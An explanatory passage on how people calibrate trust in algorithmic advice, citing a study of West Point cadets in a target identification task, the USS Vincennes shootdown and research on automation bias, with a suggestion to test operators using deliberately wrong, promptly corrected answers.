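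Training the readers may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target identification task that 702 members of the public from nine countries had also done. Everyone made their own identification before getting advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less likely than the public to rely too much on the advice. They had learnt about AI and military decisions at the academy, but they differ from the public in many other ways, and Kahn and her co-authors say they can't prove the training was responsible.

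Readers can also become too suspicious. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. They also cite a review that found people make more errors from trusting automation too much when it is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. This suggests that operators might keep readers alert by occasionally showing them a deliberately wrong answer and correcting it before anyone acts on it. Operators who try this should measure whether readers also start to reject good advice.
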